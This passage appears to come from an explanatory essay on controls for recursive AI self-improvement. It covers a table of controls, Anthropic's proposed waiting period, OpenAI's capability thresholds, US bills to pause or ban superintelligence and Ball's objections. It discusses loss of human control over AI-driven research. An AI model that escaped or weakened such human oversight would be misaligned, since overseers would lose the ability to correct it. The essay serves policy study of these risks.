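| Control | Where it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | On what outsiders know about the loop | Slows nothing by itself |
| Outside evaluators | Between building a model and putting it to work | They may lack access, time or the power to refuse |
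| Limits on pace | On the wait between rounds or the gain over a period | Capability is hard to measure |
| Required human decisions | On goals and the start of the next round | Approval can become a formality |
| Ban on full closure | On the last human step | Progress may accelerate before that step |

Reporting and testing have to begin inside the companies, because new models first help with research there. Chan and colleagues say that existing rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what to report. They suggest that companies report how much of the research AI does, how they divide their research spending and what incidents occur. A regulator could see this information in confidence, including some of what Anthropic removed from METR's public assessment.

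Evaluators could go further by working inside a company and testing each model before staff start using it. The American nuclear regulator already stations inspectors at power plants. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei called in June for mandatory tests covering loss of control and automated research. His 30 November proposals also include evaluators with "employee-like access" and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

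The same proposals contain the most direct limit on the loop. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI. Amodei suggests that a law might require 60 to 90 days. If a round of the loop now takes 13 weeks, a two-week wait reduces the number of rounds a year by about 13 per cent. If AI shortened the rest of the round to two weeks, the same wait would halve the number. A 90-day wait would limit the loop to about four rounds a year, however fast the AI worked.

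Such a wait would set a minimum for Ord's generation time, so it would also rule out singular growth. But it would not limit the gain in each round. Companies might respond by making larger jumps between models, which would make it harder to learn from small failures. They could also keep working with the old model during the wait. Ord also mentions limiting how much capability may increase per month, which would address the size of the jumps if anyone could measure them well enough.

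OpenAI's Altman and Brockman want companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. A company could therefore make its models much better at research while appearing to stay below a threshold.

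Amodei says a speed limit should keep humans in the loop, but extra time does not guarantee that it will. If staff no longer understand the research, they may approve the next round after 90 days for the same reasons they would have approved it on the first day. A rule that requires human decisions would have to ensure that people have the information, expertise and authority to say no.

Proposed bans would go further. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The bills would also permanently ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations.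 Both are still in committee, and Sanders intends to revive the legislation in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

The House bill generally applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If algorithms keep becoming about 2.5 times as efficient each year, a model that takes that many operations to train now will take only 4 × 10²⁴ a year later. The bill would then no longer cover it unless the threshold were lowered. The bill allows yearly changes to the threshold, which may be enough at the present pace, but a loop that improved efficiency tenfold in a year could far outpace them.

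Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Casar replied that slowing down is not enough and that the law must ban AI too powerful for people to control. A pause in only one country might well help the others. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways of verifying agreements before such agreements are needed. They also warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one.

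### Ball's objection to restricting AI-assisted research

Ball agrees that people should keep actual control of AI companies, and he supports embedded evaluators, audits and incident disclosure. He objects to restricting the use of AI in AI research as such. He compares current fears to a climate movement that began with concern about carbon emissions and came to treat energy use in general as a problem.

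A rule against AI that improves AI could cover much ordinary work. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), Anthony Aguirre calls the pursuit of fully autonomous self-improvement probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". A ban would have to distinguish such a pursuit from the long-standing practice of using one generation of models to help build the next, and a lawyer might struggle to classify a given programming agent.

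Ball also argues that such a ban would give up large benefits. AI that could help design dangerous chemicals could also help design better materials, and AI that finds weaknesses in software finds existing ones, which hostile states may already know about. His best argument is that safety work itself needs AI. The pause in the House bill, for example, would forbid developers to modify or fine-tune the systems it covers. Unless the bill made an exception, a company that found a dangerous fault in one of these systems could not retrain it to fix the fault.

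This is a good case against a general ban on AI-assisted research, but a weaker one against limiting its pace. Ball himself expects that AI-assisted research could soon raise the risks considerably. If governments restricted only the final handover to AI, they would do little about the first risk Chan and colleagues describe, that society has too little time. A waiting period would still let companies use AI for safety research and product development. It would also delay useful discoveries, so its supporters have to show that people would use the time to find faults they would otherwise miss.
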